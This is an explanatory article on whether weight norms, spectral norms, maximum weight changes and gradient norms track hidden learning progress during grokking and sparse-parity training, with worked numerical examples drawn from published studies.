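# Weight norms, spectral norms, maxima and gradient magnitudes as measures of training progress

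## What the statistics measure and what counts as progress

Weight norms, spectral norms, maxima and gradient norms are single numbers that summarise a neural network's internals at one moment in training. Researchers plot them throughout training to look for changes that do not appear in ordinary performance curves. A network's measured error can stay almost flat for thousands of steps and then drop sharply within a few hundred. If the network was changing all along, some property of its internal numbers ought to have changed during the flat stretch, and norms are among the easiest properties to compute. A weight norm also requires no test data and might give early warning of a new ability.

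### Weights, loss and the steps of training

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, a rectangular table of adjustable numbers called weights, and then applies a simple fixed operation such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights hold everything the network has learned. A small experimental network has a few hundred thousand of them, and a large language model has many billions.

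Training begins from random weights. A number called the seed fixes that draw and the other random choices of the run, such as the order of the data. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, so lower is better. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. At every step the training program computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the rule in a form that amounts to this:

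new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move for a given gradient, and λ is the weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step regardless of the loss. AdamW, the optimiser in many experiments on delayed learning, usually multiplies the two, so a weight decay of 1 with a learning rate of 0.001 removes a thousandth of every weight per step. Without gradient updates to offset this decay, a weight would halve in about 700 steps. A weight norm can therefore fall smoothly for a long time without any learning.

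Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, partly to recover from crashes. Anyone who has the checkpoints can compute weight statistics long after the run has ended. Gradients are less convenient because someone has to log them during training or recompute them by running training examples through the saved network.

Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. If every weight just before such a layer doubles, the layer cancels the change, so the network behaves as before even though every norm of those weights has doubled.

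In some settings, a network fits its training data early but gives right answers on unseen data only much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which works with remainders, as on a clock face, under 384 combinations of task, network width, data, learning rate and weight decay. Among the runs that generalised, the delay ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. During the delay, accuracy is nearly perfect on the training data but stays low on unseen data, and it is hard to tell from either curve how much longer the delay will last.

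### The norms and what moves them

The L2 norm of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares:

L2 = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The L2 norm of the weights is the straight-line distance from the current weights to the point where all weights are zero. For a single matrix, it is also called the Frobenius norm. The norm squares each weight before summing, so large weights dominate it.

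The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead:

L1 = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

A thousand weights of 0.01 contribute as much to the L1 norm as one weight of 10, but their L2 norm is about 0.3. Dividing the L1 norm by the L2 norm measures sparsity, meaning how few weights make up the total. The ratio is 1 when a single weight is non-zero and √n when all n weights have the same size, so a lower ratio means sparser weights. Doubling every weight does not change the ratio.

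The maximum norm is the largest absolute value in the set, max |wᵢ|. Because it depends on only one weight at a time, it can show growth in a few connections that would be negligible in a sum over a million.

The spectral norm depends on what a matrix does to the vectors that pass through it:

σ₁ = the largest value of L2(Wx) / L2(x) over all non-zero vectors x

A 2-by-2 matrix turns the circle of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes are the matrix's singular values, and the spectral norm is the larger one. It grows when the matrix stretches its most-stretched direction further, but it can stay the same when the matrix stretches other directions more. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, so the spectral norm never exceeds it and equals it only when the other singular values are zero.

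The gradient norm applies the L2 formula to the gradient:

gradient norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²), where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for weight i

It responds to how steeply the loss slopes at the current weights, and also to which examples happened to be in the batch.

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compute fourteen weight statistics at every checkpoint and sort them by purpose. They use the L1 norm, the L2 norm and their ratio to describe how the weights spread out in space, and the spectral norm to describe the function that a layer computes. They recommend following several statistics together, since no single one captures everything. Three small matrices with the same L2 norm illustrate this.

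| Matrix | L2 norm | Spectral norm | Maximum norm | L1 norm | L1/L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 4): 3 and 4 on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1.4 |
| diag(5, 0): one entry of 5, zeros elsewhere | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| every entry 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 2 |

The matrix diag(3, 4) stretches one direction by 3 and another by 4. If training turned it into diag(5, 0), the layer would stretch the first direction by 5 and lose the second altogether. That would be a large change in what the layer does, but the L2 norm of its weights would be 5 both before and after. The spectral norm would rise from 4 to 5.

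Like diag(5, 0), the third matrix stretches a single direction by a factor of 5, in this case the diagonal (1, 1), and sends every vector perpendicular to it to zero. It is diag(5, 0) in rotated coordinates, so the two matrices have the same L2 norm and the same spectral norm. Their maximum norms and L1/L2 ratios differ because these measures depend on how the total magnitude is distributed among individual weights.

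A related quantity is weight movement, the difference between the current weights and the weights at initialisation. Its norm can be large even when the norm of the weights has not changed. For example, a layer that starts at diag(3, 4) and ends at diag(5, 0) has moved by diag(2, −4), which has an L2 norm of about 4.5 and a maximum norm of 4, but the L2 norm of the weights is 5 at both points.

"Weight norm" can refer to different calculations. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, plot the sum of squared weights without taking the square root. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, adds together the separate L2 norms of the network's weight arrays. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists both the norm of the whole network and the mean norm over layers among its logged statistics. In a network of two matrices with L2 norms of 3 and 4,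 the sum of squares is 25, the sum of norms is 7, the whole-network norm is 5 and the mean is 3.5. If the two norms then become 5 and 0, the sum of squares and the whole-network norm stay the same, while the sum of norms and the mean fall by 29 per cent. Two papers could therefore report the same training run differently, one with a change in weight norm and the other without.

Hu and colleagues write ‖W‖₂ for the spectral norm, while *The Order Is The Message* uses the same symbol for a layer's L2 norm. Hu and colleagues' formula for the L2 norm is evidently a misprint, since it takes the square root of each squared weight separately and so reduces to the L1 norm.

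All of these statistics take little compute on a small network. The L2 and maximum norms need one pass over the weights. Singular values take a lot of compute for very large matrices, so Hu and colleagues recommend approximating them, for example from a compressed sketch of the matrix.

### When a statistic counts as a progress measure

Many statistics change during training, but most are no use for judging how far learning has progressed. Barak and colleagues call the useful ones progress measures, which they define as scalar functions of the training algorithm's state, such as its current weights, that predict the time to successful convergence. They introduced the idea to study sparse parity, a task on which the loss stays flat for most of training. They wanted to know whether the network was making progress during that time or searching at random until it found the answer. A memoryless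 random search has the same expected time remaining however long it has already run, so nothing in its current state could be used to predict how close it is to success. If some statistic does predict this, that is evidence that the network was making progress. Their own example is the largest change in any single weight since initialisation.

The definition leaves open how good the prediction has to be. Any quantity that grows with time, including the step counter, correlates with the time remaining within a single run. A harder test is whether the quantity, measured at the same stage of each run, predicts which runs will finish sooner.

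Kataria tracked the weight norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real gap between memorising the training data and generalising. In all 14, the norm fell across the gap. The norm's level at the moment of memorisation had almost no correlation with the time of generalisation (a rank correlation of 0.06), but runs whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. By Barak and colleagues' definition, the rate of fall is therefore a candidate measure of progress, while the level is not. The evidence for the rate is limited, because the runs also differed in weight decay, which speeds up both the fall and generalisation, and 14 runs are too few to separate the effect of weight decay from that of the rate.

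Nanda and colleagues set a stricter standard, describing hidden progress measures as metrics that precede the sudden change, are causally linked to it, and vary more smoothly than it does. The causal requirement is the most demanding, because a metric can precede the change and vary smoothly without affecting it. To establish a causal link, an experimenter has to change the quantity itself and see whether the timing of learning changes too. Their standard is looser in another respect, since it does not require a metric to predict when the change will happen, and they say their own measures cannot do so.

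Those measures also differ in kind from a norm. The team first analyzed a finished network that had learned modular addition, found that it used waves at five particular frequencies, and defined two quantities from that finding. Restricted loss is the network's loss after the experimenter removes every other frequency from its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training data after the experimenter removes only those five. Both losses, computed at earlier checkpoints, changed steadily well before the network's answers on unseen data improved.

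*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, defines a progress measure as a scalar computed from a model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms. According to the survey, researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

A measure of that sort has a clear meaning because its inventors know what it tracks. But nobody can compute it during the run it describes, since the five frequencies are known only after training ends and someone has done the analysis. Norms can be computed at every step, on any network, before anyone knows what the network will learn, but the reason for a change in a norm is open to dispute.

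### Two senses of "phase transition"

Papers in this area call the sudden improvement a phase transition, a term they use in at least two senses. Loosely, it means any sudden and lasting change in what a network does. Hu and colleagues define it as a period of training that contains an inflection in the loss, a point where the curve starts bending the other way, with no later return to chance performance. A gentle S-shaped curve also has an inflection, so their definition requires the change to last but not to be abrupt. Barez and colleagues use the term even more broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or in internal representations, and do not assume that the two kinds of shift coincide or that either is discontinuous.

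The strict sense of "phase transition" comes from physics. In a sample with finitely many particles, every measurable quantity changes smoothly, if sometimes steeply, and a true jump or singularity exists only in the limit of infinite size. Physicists therefore compare samples of different sizes. The change is a phase transition if it keeps sharpening without limit as the sample grows, and a smooth crossover if the sharpening levels off. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, apply this test to machine learning and conclude that a steep curve from a system of one size neither establishes nor rules out a phase transition. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) similarly calls for well-defined quantities and an analysis across sizes, and treats grokking as something to measure rather than only to compare with physics.

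A phase transition in the strict sense is also plotted against a property of the setup, such as the amount of training data or the network's width, rather than against training time. Bi and colleagues look for a transition as they vary the share of all possible examples in the training set, and they measure each network's internal state at the end of its training. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), which argues for a transition in the physicists' sense, produces the change in one experiment by narrowing the network from 2,800 units to 700. A sharp change in a plot against training steps is therefore not itself a strict phase transition, though it may accompany one.

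"Abrupt change" is a safer name for the cliff in the plot. It means a large shift in a plotted statistic between nearby checkpoints. Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. A rise that takes 800 steps looks like a sudden jump if the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

### Signals that lead and signals that coincide

A leading signal moves before the network's behaviour changes, a coincident signal moves at the same time, and some statistics move only afterwards. A coincident signal can help to date a change in a finished run but cannot be used to predict one.

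Golwala defines lead time as the step at which the network generalises minus the step at which the statistic triggers a warning, so a positive lead time means the warning came first. In these experiments, generalisation means accuracy above 95 per cent on unseen data, and the weight norm triggers a warning when it drops below 75 per cent of its value at step 3,000. On modular multiplication, the warning came after generalisation for all eight seeds, by 450 steps on average. Golwala concludes that the falling norm is a consequence of generalisation, not a precursor. The result for another task, composing permutations of five objects, fits that conclusion poorly. In a single run, the weight norm triggered a warning at step 7,600 and the network generalised at step 20,200, a lead of 12,600 steps.

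Whether the weight norm leads or lags generalisation depends on the task and on the threshold the experimenter chooses. In Kataria's 14 runs, the norm had fallen to a median of 42 per cent of its value at memorisation by the time the network generalised. In the typical run, it would therefore have crossed a threshold of 75 per cent of that value before generalisation. The two studies use different networks and baselines, so their results do not contradict each other, but a claim that the norm "lags" is incomplete unless it states the threshold.

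Lead time alone is not enough to judge an alarm, since one that goes off at step 1 of every run has a long lead time but is useless. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore specifies the threshold, false positive rate and lead time together. It also finds that norms strongly indicate which regime a whole run belongs to, which is different from locating the moment of change within a run.

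People who work on AI safety have the most to gain from a signal that reliably precedes a new capability. Barez and colleagues point out that if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model, and a hazardous capability could arrive between one test and the next. They also say that nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective, because researchers knew that the change had happened, and when, before they looked for its precursors. Golwala came closer to a fair test by fixing the thresholds on one separate seed before the main experiments, but used the kind of task where grokking was already expected.

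## How the largest weight change reveals learning behind a flat loss

Barak and colleagues' evidence for hidden progress comes from an artificial task, sparse parity. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb with n switches, only k of which are connected. Flipping a connected switch changes the state of the bulb, whatever the positions of the others. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which k are connected.

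In the mathematical version, every input is a list of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the k hidden bits. If k is 3 and the hidden bits are the first three, the label is x₁x₂x₃.

### Why the loss gives no feedback

Suppose the true label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₄, which has two of the three bits right. Multiplying the guess by the true label gives x₃x₄, because a bit times itself is 1. The product of two random bits is +1 half the time, so the guess matches the label on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with no correct bits has the same accuracy. With 50 bits and k = 3 there are 19,600 subsets, and the 19,599 wrong ones all have 50% accuracy.

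In principle, a number of examples proportional to k log n is enough to identify the hidden bits. But any method that works only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does in practice, needs a number of computations that grows roughly as n to the power k.

A neural network's output, like any function of n bits, is a weighted sum of products of those bits. Only one of these products, the product of exactly the k hidden bits, correlates with the label. Accuracy stays near 50 per cent until that product makes up a noticeable part of the output.

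In most of their experiments, Barak and colleagues drew fresh random examples at every step, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise. The training loss therefore stayed flat along with the loss on unseen examples. This differs from grokking, where the training loss falls early.

### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen main types of network, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with unusual activation functions such as a sine wave, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. They tried 10, 20 and 30 input bits, two to four hidden bits, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates tested. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and two-layer networks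 barely wide enough to represent the task also learned it, but only with batches of at least 16.

Nearly all these networks showed a long plateau and then a rapid drop in error. A network that wandered at random until it found the answer would produce a similar curve, so the team looked for ways to distinguish random search from learning during the plateau.

On small problems, the number of steps needed to succeed grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. The networks' random starting weights did not favour functions of only a few bits, so a blind search would have had to cover a space that grows exponentially with n. For 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁵ subsets in total, compared with 19,600 of size three.

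The team also ran training a million times, and no run succeeded near the start. If the runs had been drawing subsets at random, each draw would have had the same chance of success, and about 10,000 runs would have finished within the first 1 per cent of the average search time.

The variation between runs came mainly from the starting weights. Loss curves and finishing times differed greatly between initialisations, but were similar when the researchers repeated a run from the same initialisation with different random examples. A random search would also depend on the random draws it makes during training.

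When Barak and colleagues widened a two-layer network up to three million hidden units, the time to success levelled off. Independent searches would have kept getting faster with width, since a thousand running in parallel would find the answer about a thousand times sooner than one. Networks could also still learn the hidden bits when the researchers flipped up to 49 per cent of the labels at random. This rules out Gaussian elimination, an algebraic shortcut that solves parity quickly but only when the labels have no errors.

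### The Fourier gap

What the networks do instead follows from the gradient at the very first step. The simplest case is one neuron with all n weights equal to 1. It adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the loss is minus the label times the output, the gradient for weight i is

gradient for weight i = −average of (y × xᵢ × gate)

where y is the label and the gate is 1 if the inputs add up to more than zero and 0 if they do not.

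The product y × xᵢ depends on whether bit i is one of the hidden bits. If it is, xᵢ appears twice and cancels, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, y × xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient for a weight therefore measures how well the gate correlates with a product of k − 1 bits if the weight is relevant, or k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant.

The gate is a majority vote that opens when most bits are +1. With two hidden bits, we compare a single bit with a product of three bits. A single bit is modestly correlated with the majority because it counts toward the vote, and a product of three bits is much more weakly correlated with it. Barak and colleagues define the Fourier gap as the margin by which the shorter products' correlations exceed the longer ones' in absolute size. The name comes from Fourier analysis, where products of bits are the building blocks of functions of bits,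 as pure waves are for sound.

When the number of inputs n is odd and the number of hidden bits k is even, the relevant gradient entries are exactly (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large in magnitude as the irrelevant ones. With 51 inputs and two hidden bits, the factor is 49, and the entries are about 0.056 and 0.0011 in magnitude. Someone who could measure this first gradient accurately could solve the task just by picking out the two largest entries, even though the neuron's accuracy at that point is no better than chance.

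When k is odd, both products have an even number of bits, and their correlation with a plain majority vote is zero by symmetry. The neuron then needs a bias, a constant added to its sum, to break the symmetry.

Barak and colleagues proved that a standard two-layer network learns parity this way, but only for even k, starting weights of +1 or −1, and batches of around nᵏ examples, which are large enough for the hidden bits to stand out after a single step. Most of their experiments used far smaller batches and other starting weights. To see whether the same explanation could apply there, they computed exact gradients on small problems by averaging over every possible input. With other random starting weights, they found gaps as large as the majority vote's reasonably often. In a sine-wave neuron, the gap was smaller at first and grew during training, which the theory does not explain.

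The size of the gap varies from neuron to neuron, which helps to explain why the starting weights matter. Edelman and colleagues show that each neuron's gap at initialisation determines how many examples it needs to find the hidden bits. When training data are scarce, a wider layer succeeds more often because it is more likely to contain a neuron with favourable starting weights. Width therefore reduces the amount of data needed, which is consistent with the finding that it brings no proportional gain in speed.

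### Why the maximum picks out the relevant weights

A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. In the example with 51 inputs, a batch of 32 examples gives each entry a random error of about 0.125, more than twice the relevant entries' true size of 0.056, so a single step provides little information about which bits matter.

Training adds up many steps. Without weight decay, the movement of the weights since initialisation is the sum of all the updates so far:

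current weights − initial weights = −η × (sum of all batch gradients)

As long as the underlying gradient stays about the same, this movement is a running estimate of it. Each step pushes a relevant weight in the same direction, so its movement grows in proportion to the number of steps t. The pushes on an irrelevant weight are mostly random and partly cancel, so its movement grows only as √t.

After 100 steps in the example, the steady push has moved each relevant weight by about 5.6 times the learning rate. Noise has moved the typical irrelevant weight by 1.25 times the learning rate, and the furthest of the 49 by about 3 times. The maximum norm of the movement is around 6, compared with about 3 for pure noise, while the L2 norm is about 12, compared with 9. Learning therefore doubles the maximum norm but raises the L2 norm by only a third, because the L2 norm also includes the noise in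 all 49 irrelevant weights. Before about step 30, noise would hide the learning in the maximum norm too.

Barak and colleagues therefore plotted the maximum norm of weight movement. It is more practical than the Fourier gap because it requires only the initial and current checkpoints. They computed the Fourier gap by averaging over every possible input, with the hidden bits already known.

Their plots show individual weights of a sine-wave neuron and of a small two-layer network alongside the loss. The relevant weights diverge from the rest while the loss and accuracy remain flat. The loss shows progress only once the relevant weights have overtaken all the irrelevant ones. The maximum norm of the movement rises during the plateau, and its curve looks clearly different from the curve for a network trained on noise. For the two-layer network, the researchers took the maximum over the whole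 first layer, whose neurons tend to learn the hidden bits at different times.

The comparison with noise is needed because the maximum of many random walks also rises. If the curve rises faster than it does on noise, the gradients have a consistent direction.

Barak and colleagues present the curves as further evidence against a memoryless search and as a first look at how to measure progress, not as proof that the Fourier gap is the mechanism. They acknowledge that for some algorithms even the step counter would qualify as a progress measure. They do not describe how the maximum should grow over time or test how well its value at a given step predicts when a run will succeed.

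The error does not always plateau. In two-layer networks whose activation function raises its input to the power k, it fell steadily from the start when the network was wide and the batches were large, so ordinary performance curves already show the progress.

### A product network worked through

Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network whose average gradient can be calculated exactly. The network splits the inputs into k equal blocks, each containing one hidden bit, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums. With the loss used above, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. For each relevant weight, it is minus the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks.

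Take three blocks of 10,000 inputs each, with all weights starting at 1, and let training proceed in infinitely small steps along the exact gradient. The three relevant weights stay equal to one another. If w is their common value, each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t)

The weight doubles by t = 0.5, reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and grows without limit as t approaches 1.

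In each block, the weighted sum is w times the hidden bit plus the sum of 9,999 irrelevant bits, which is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 100. If the irrelevant sum is smaller than w in absolute value, the block's sign always matches its hidden bit; otherwise it matches half the time. When w is 10, the irrelevant sum is small enough about 8 per cent of the time. The network's answer is reliable only if this happens in all three blocks, which has a probability of about 0.0005. Otherwise the answer is right half the time, so the accuracy is 50 per cent plus half of 0.05 per cent, or about 50.03 per cent.

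| Time t | Relevant weight | L2 norm of one block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100.0 | 50.00% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100.0 | 50.00% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100.5 | 50.03% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 105.4 | 50.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 141.4 | 66% |
| 0.996 | 250 | 269 | 98% |

At t = 0.9 the largest weight has grown tenfold, but the L2 norm has risen by only half a per cent, and no realistic test would distinguish the accuracy from chance. Accuracy reaches 51 per cent only at about t = 0.97. The time remaining, 1 − t, equals 1/w, where w is the largest weight, so the largest weight is a perfect progress measure in this network.

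Barak and colleagues' Theorem 6 bounds the share of training time that remains once the error has fallen to 49 per cent. For k of at least 3, this share is at most a constant times the block size to the power 1 − k/2. When k = 3, the power is −1/2, so making the blocks a hundred times larger cuts the share to about a tenth, from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. With k = 4 and blocks of 10,000, the network spends about 99.96 per cent of its training time below 51 per cent accuracy.

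The theorem's title refers to a loss plateau, but the theorem itself is about the error rate. The average loss in this network is −w³, which has already fallen from −1 to −1,000 by t = 0.9. This drop would be hard to measure in practice, because the loss on a single example varies by about a million in either direction, and reducing the sampling error to 1,000 would take around a million examples. The measured loss can therefore look flat while the average loss is falling, if the test sample is too small.

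Subtracting the initial weights and taking the maximum both help make the relevant weight visible. With exact gradients, subtraction alone is enough because only one weight in each block moves. At t = 0.9, the L2 norm of the movement is 9, the same as its maximum norm. With real batches, noise also moves the irrelevant weights. If each of the 9,999 irrelevant weights had drifted by 0.1, their combined movement would have an L2 norm of about 10, slightly more than the relevant weight's 9, but the maximum norm would still be 9.

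### A few neurons grow while the rest shrink

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found a similar pattern at the level of whole neurons. They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the parity of three bits hidden among 40. The networks grok when trained with weight decay on a fixed set of 1,000 examples.

To find out which neurons the network's predictions depended on, the researchers removed neurons in order, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. In five runs with different seeds, the trained networks needed only 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 of their 1,000 neurons. The researchers then tracked the average norm of those neurons throughout training. It was about the same as the norm of the other neurons, and of a random group of equal size, until slightly before generalisation. Then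 it rose rapidly, while the norm of the other neurons slowly declined. Results were consistent in networks with a tenth of the weight decay and in networks trained on parity with four hidden bits.

The curves of individual neurons show one group replacing another. Neurons that dominated while the network was fitting its training data grew a little and then shrank towards zero, while those in the small final group were inactive early on and then grew suddenly. After the transition, the small group alone reproduced the full network's predictions on the test set, and the accuracy of the other neurons fell.

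A norm of the whole network combines these opposite movements. In an invented example, 1,000 neurons each start with a norm of 1, then six grow to 5 and the other 994 shrink to 0.9. The largest neuron norm rises fivefold, but the L2 norm of the layer falls from 31.6 to 30.9, a 2 per cent drop that looks like ordinary weight decay.

Merrill and colleagues identified the important neurons from the finished network, so nobody could have plotted their curves during training. But the largest neuron norm in a layer can be measured at every checkpoint without knowing which neurons will matter. It is unclear how much warning this would give, since the growth began only slightly before the network generalised. They think the growth probably caused the small group of neurons to become dominant, but they did not test this by limiting those neurons' growth.

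*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) provides some evidence from interventions.

The experiments tested various combinations of seven brain-inspired rules added to training, and networks grokked sparse parity sooner when they formed a small working subnetwork. The fifteen best combinations all included homeostasis and structural plasticity. In the best runs, about 71 per cent of hidden neurons became inactive. The average neuron's Hoyer sparsity, a version of the L1/L2 ratio rescaled so that 1 means a single non-zero weight, rose from about 0.50 to 0.86. The results support a link between concentration and faster learning, but they don't isolate the growth of a few norms as the cause, because these rules alter much else about training.

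### Where a maximum misleads

If a single connection grows because of an unstable step or an unusual batch, the largest weight change jumps just as it would if the network had found a hidden bit. It also doesn't show how many weights have moved. Plotting the ten or twenty largest changes together takes almost no extra work and shows whether one weight or a group is changing much more than the rest.

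The maximum also depends on how many weights there are. If the changes are random, the largest of 51 weight changes is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of a million is about 5. A large layer will therefore show a higher maximum than a small one even if neither is learning. The safest baseline is a second run of the same network on random labels, as in Barak and colleagues' comparison with noise, though this would take a lot of compute for a large model.

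With weight decay, the largest weight change can occur in weights that the network discards. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a training rule that moves a weight by a fixed amount if its gradient entry exceeds a threshold and otherwise leaves it to weight decay. The rule cuts the number of examples that the theory requires from about nᵏ⁺¹ to about nᵏ⁻¹. All weights start at +1 or −1, and training brings the network close to a solution in which relevant weights have size 1 and irrelevant weights are zero. An irrelevant weight therefore has to move by 1, while a relevant weight that starts with the right sign need not move at all. The L1/L2 ratio would be a better guide in this case, because it would fall from 10 to 2 for a neuron with 100 inputs and four hidden bits.

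The choice of optimiser also matters, because the argument for measuring weight movement assumes that each step is proportional to the gradient. Kou and colleagues note that Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, can behave much like a rule that uses only the gradient's sign. Under such a rule, a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, so the movement reflects the gradient's consistency rather than its size.

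The maximum also works unusually well for sparse parity, because each relevant input has its own weight in every first-layer neuron. A change with an L2 norm of 5 is obvious if it falls on one weight, but spread evenly over 10,000 weights it moves each by only 0.05. Networks that learn modular addition with waves are closer to the second case, since a wave runs across all the input numbers and no single weight has to stand out. Even for parity, Hu and colleagues used many statistics together to fit a hidden Markov model, which divides training into stages.

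## Why the total weight norm rises and falls during grokking

A network that learns modular addition with waves changes many weights at once, so researchers usually track the total weight norm instead of the largest single change. Nanda and colleagues plotted this norm for a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so one epoch (a full pass through the data) is one step. The network had no normalisation layers, so scaling its weights changed its output.

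### Three phases in one run

The finished network places each number on several circles, one per frequency. For the number a at frequency k, it stores the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. Its middle layers combine the values for a and b into the sine and cosine of the sum of their angles. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the right answer.

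Restricted loss, which keeps only the network's five frequencies, falls as the wave method becomes accurate. Excluded loss, which removes those frequencies, rises when the network comes to depend on the waves for its training answers. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so they survive the removal. Nanda and colleagues note that someone who expects a wave solution but doesn't know the final frequencies can compute excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value. They report broadly similar curves.

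The run divides into three phases. During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell while test loss and restricted loss stayed high. During circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss were both flat, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights fell smoothly. During cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000, test loss and the sum of squared weights both dropped sharply. The norm therefore begins its slow fall thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps, and its sharp drop coincides with the jump.

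Their account begins with the fall, but other experiments on similar tasks show that the norm rises first. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the norm climbs during memorisation, peaks near step 340 in the run plotted, and then declines until the network generalises. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026), a broad and rather speculative preprint, reports a peak about 1,050 steps before grokking in 92 per cent of runs.

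The peak in total weight norm only weakly predicts how much later a model will generalise. Nanda and colleagues trained models from five random seeds, and all five had memorised the training data by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to other group operations, including the composition of permutations of five objects. Networks grokked this task consistently across 50 seeds. They represented each permutation as a matrix and multiplied the matrices, a method that includes the circles of modular addition as a special case. The network that the team studied most closely learned two sets of matrices. It learned the first, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd, around epoch 250, and the second, a set of 4-by-4 matrices, around epoch 50,000.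 Chughtai and colleagues also link grokking to the relationship between performance and weight norms. But a total norm adds the two sets together, so it could not show that the network learned them at such different times.

### Why a general rule needs less norm

The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and the loss depends on how far the right answer's score exceeds the rest. If all the wrong answers score the same and the right one leads by m, the loss is

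loss = ln(1 + 112 × e^(−m))

When the correct answer's logit leads the others by 10, the loss is about 0.005. A lead of 20 gives 0.00000023, close to the finished network's test loss of 0.00000024. The loss never reaches zero, so even at perfect accuracy a larger lead still reduces it, and the easiest way to increase the lead is to make the weights larger. Weight decay counteracts this growth. Its effect increases with the size of the weights, while the benefit of a larger lead shrinks exponentially, so the two balance at some norm.

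The point where they balance depends on how large a logit lead a solution gets from a given norm, which Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call efficiency in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They measured it in networks that contained only a memorising mechanism or only a generalising one, varying the weight decay and the size of the training set. As the training set grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits because they had to store each extra example, while generalising networks needed the same norm at every size.

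With enough data, the general rule needs a smaller weight norm than memorising does, but with very little data it needs a larger one. Nanda and colleagues' experiments fit this. Networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With a modulus of 53, 30 per cent of the pairs is only about 840 examples, and networks trained on that many never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. The team suspects that memorising so few examples takes too little norm for the weaker decay to push the network towards the general rule.

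In between, training can end with middling test accuracy, as it did in at least 6 of 200 runs by Varma and colleagues. Many of their other runs stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

An invented example shows how the norm can fall while the training loss stays flat. Suppose the memorising part of a network uses 4 units of squared norm for each point of lead, and the general rule uses 1. A lead of 10 then takes 40 units if the network only memorises and 10 if it only uses the rule. Halfway through the change from memorising to the rule, each part supplies a lead of 5, and the squared norm is 20 + 5 = 25. The squared norm has fallen by more than a third, but the training loss has not changed because the lead on the training data has stayed at 10.

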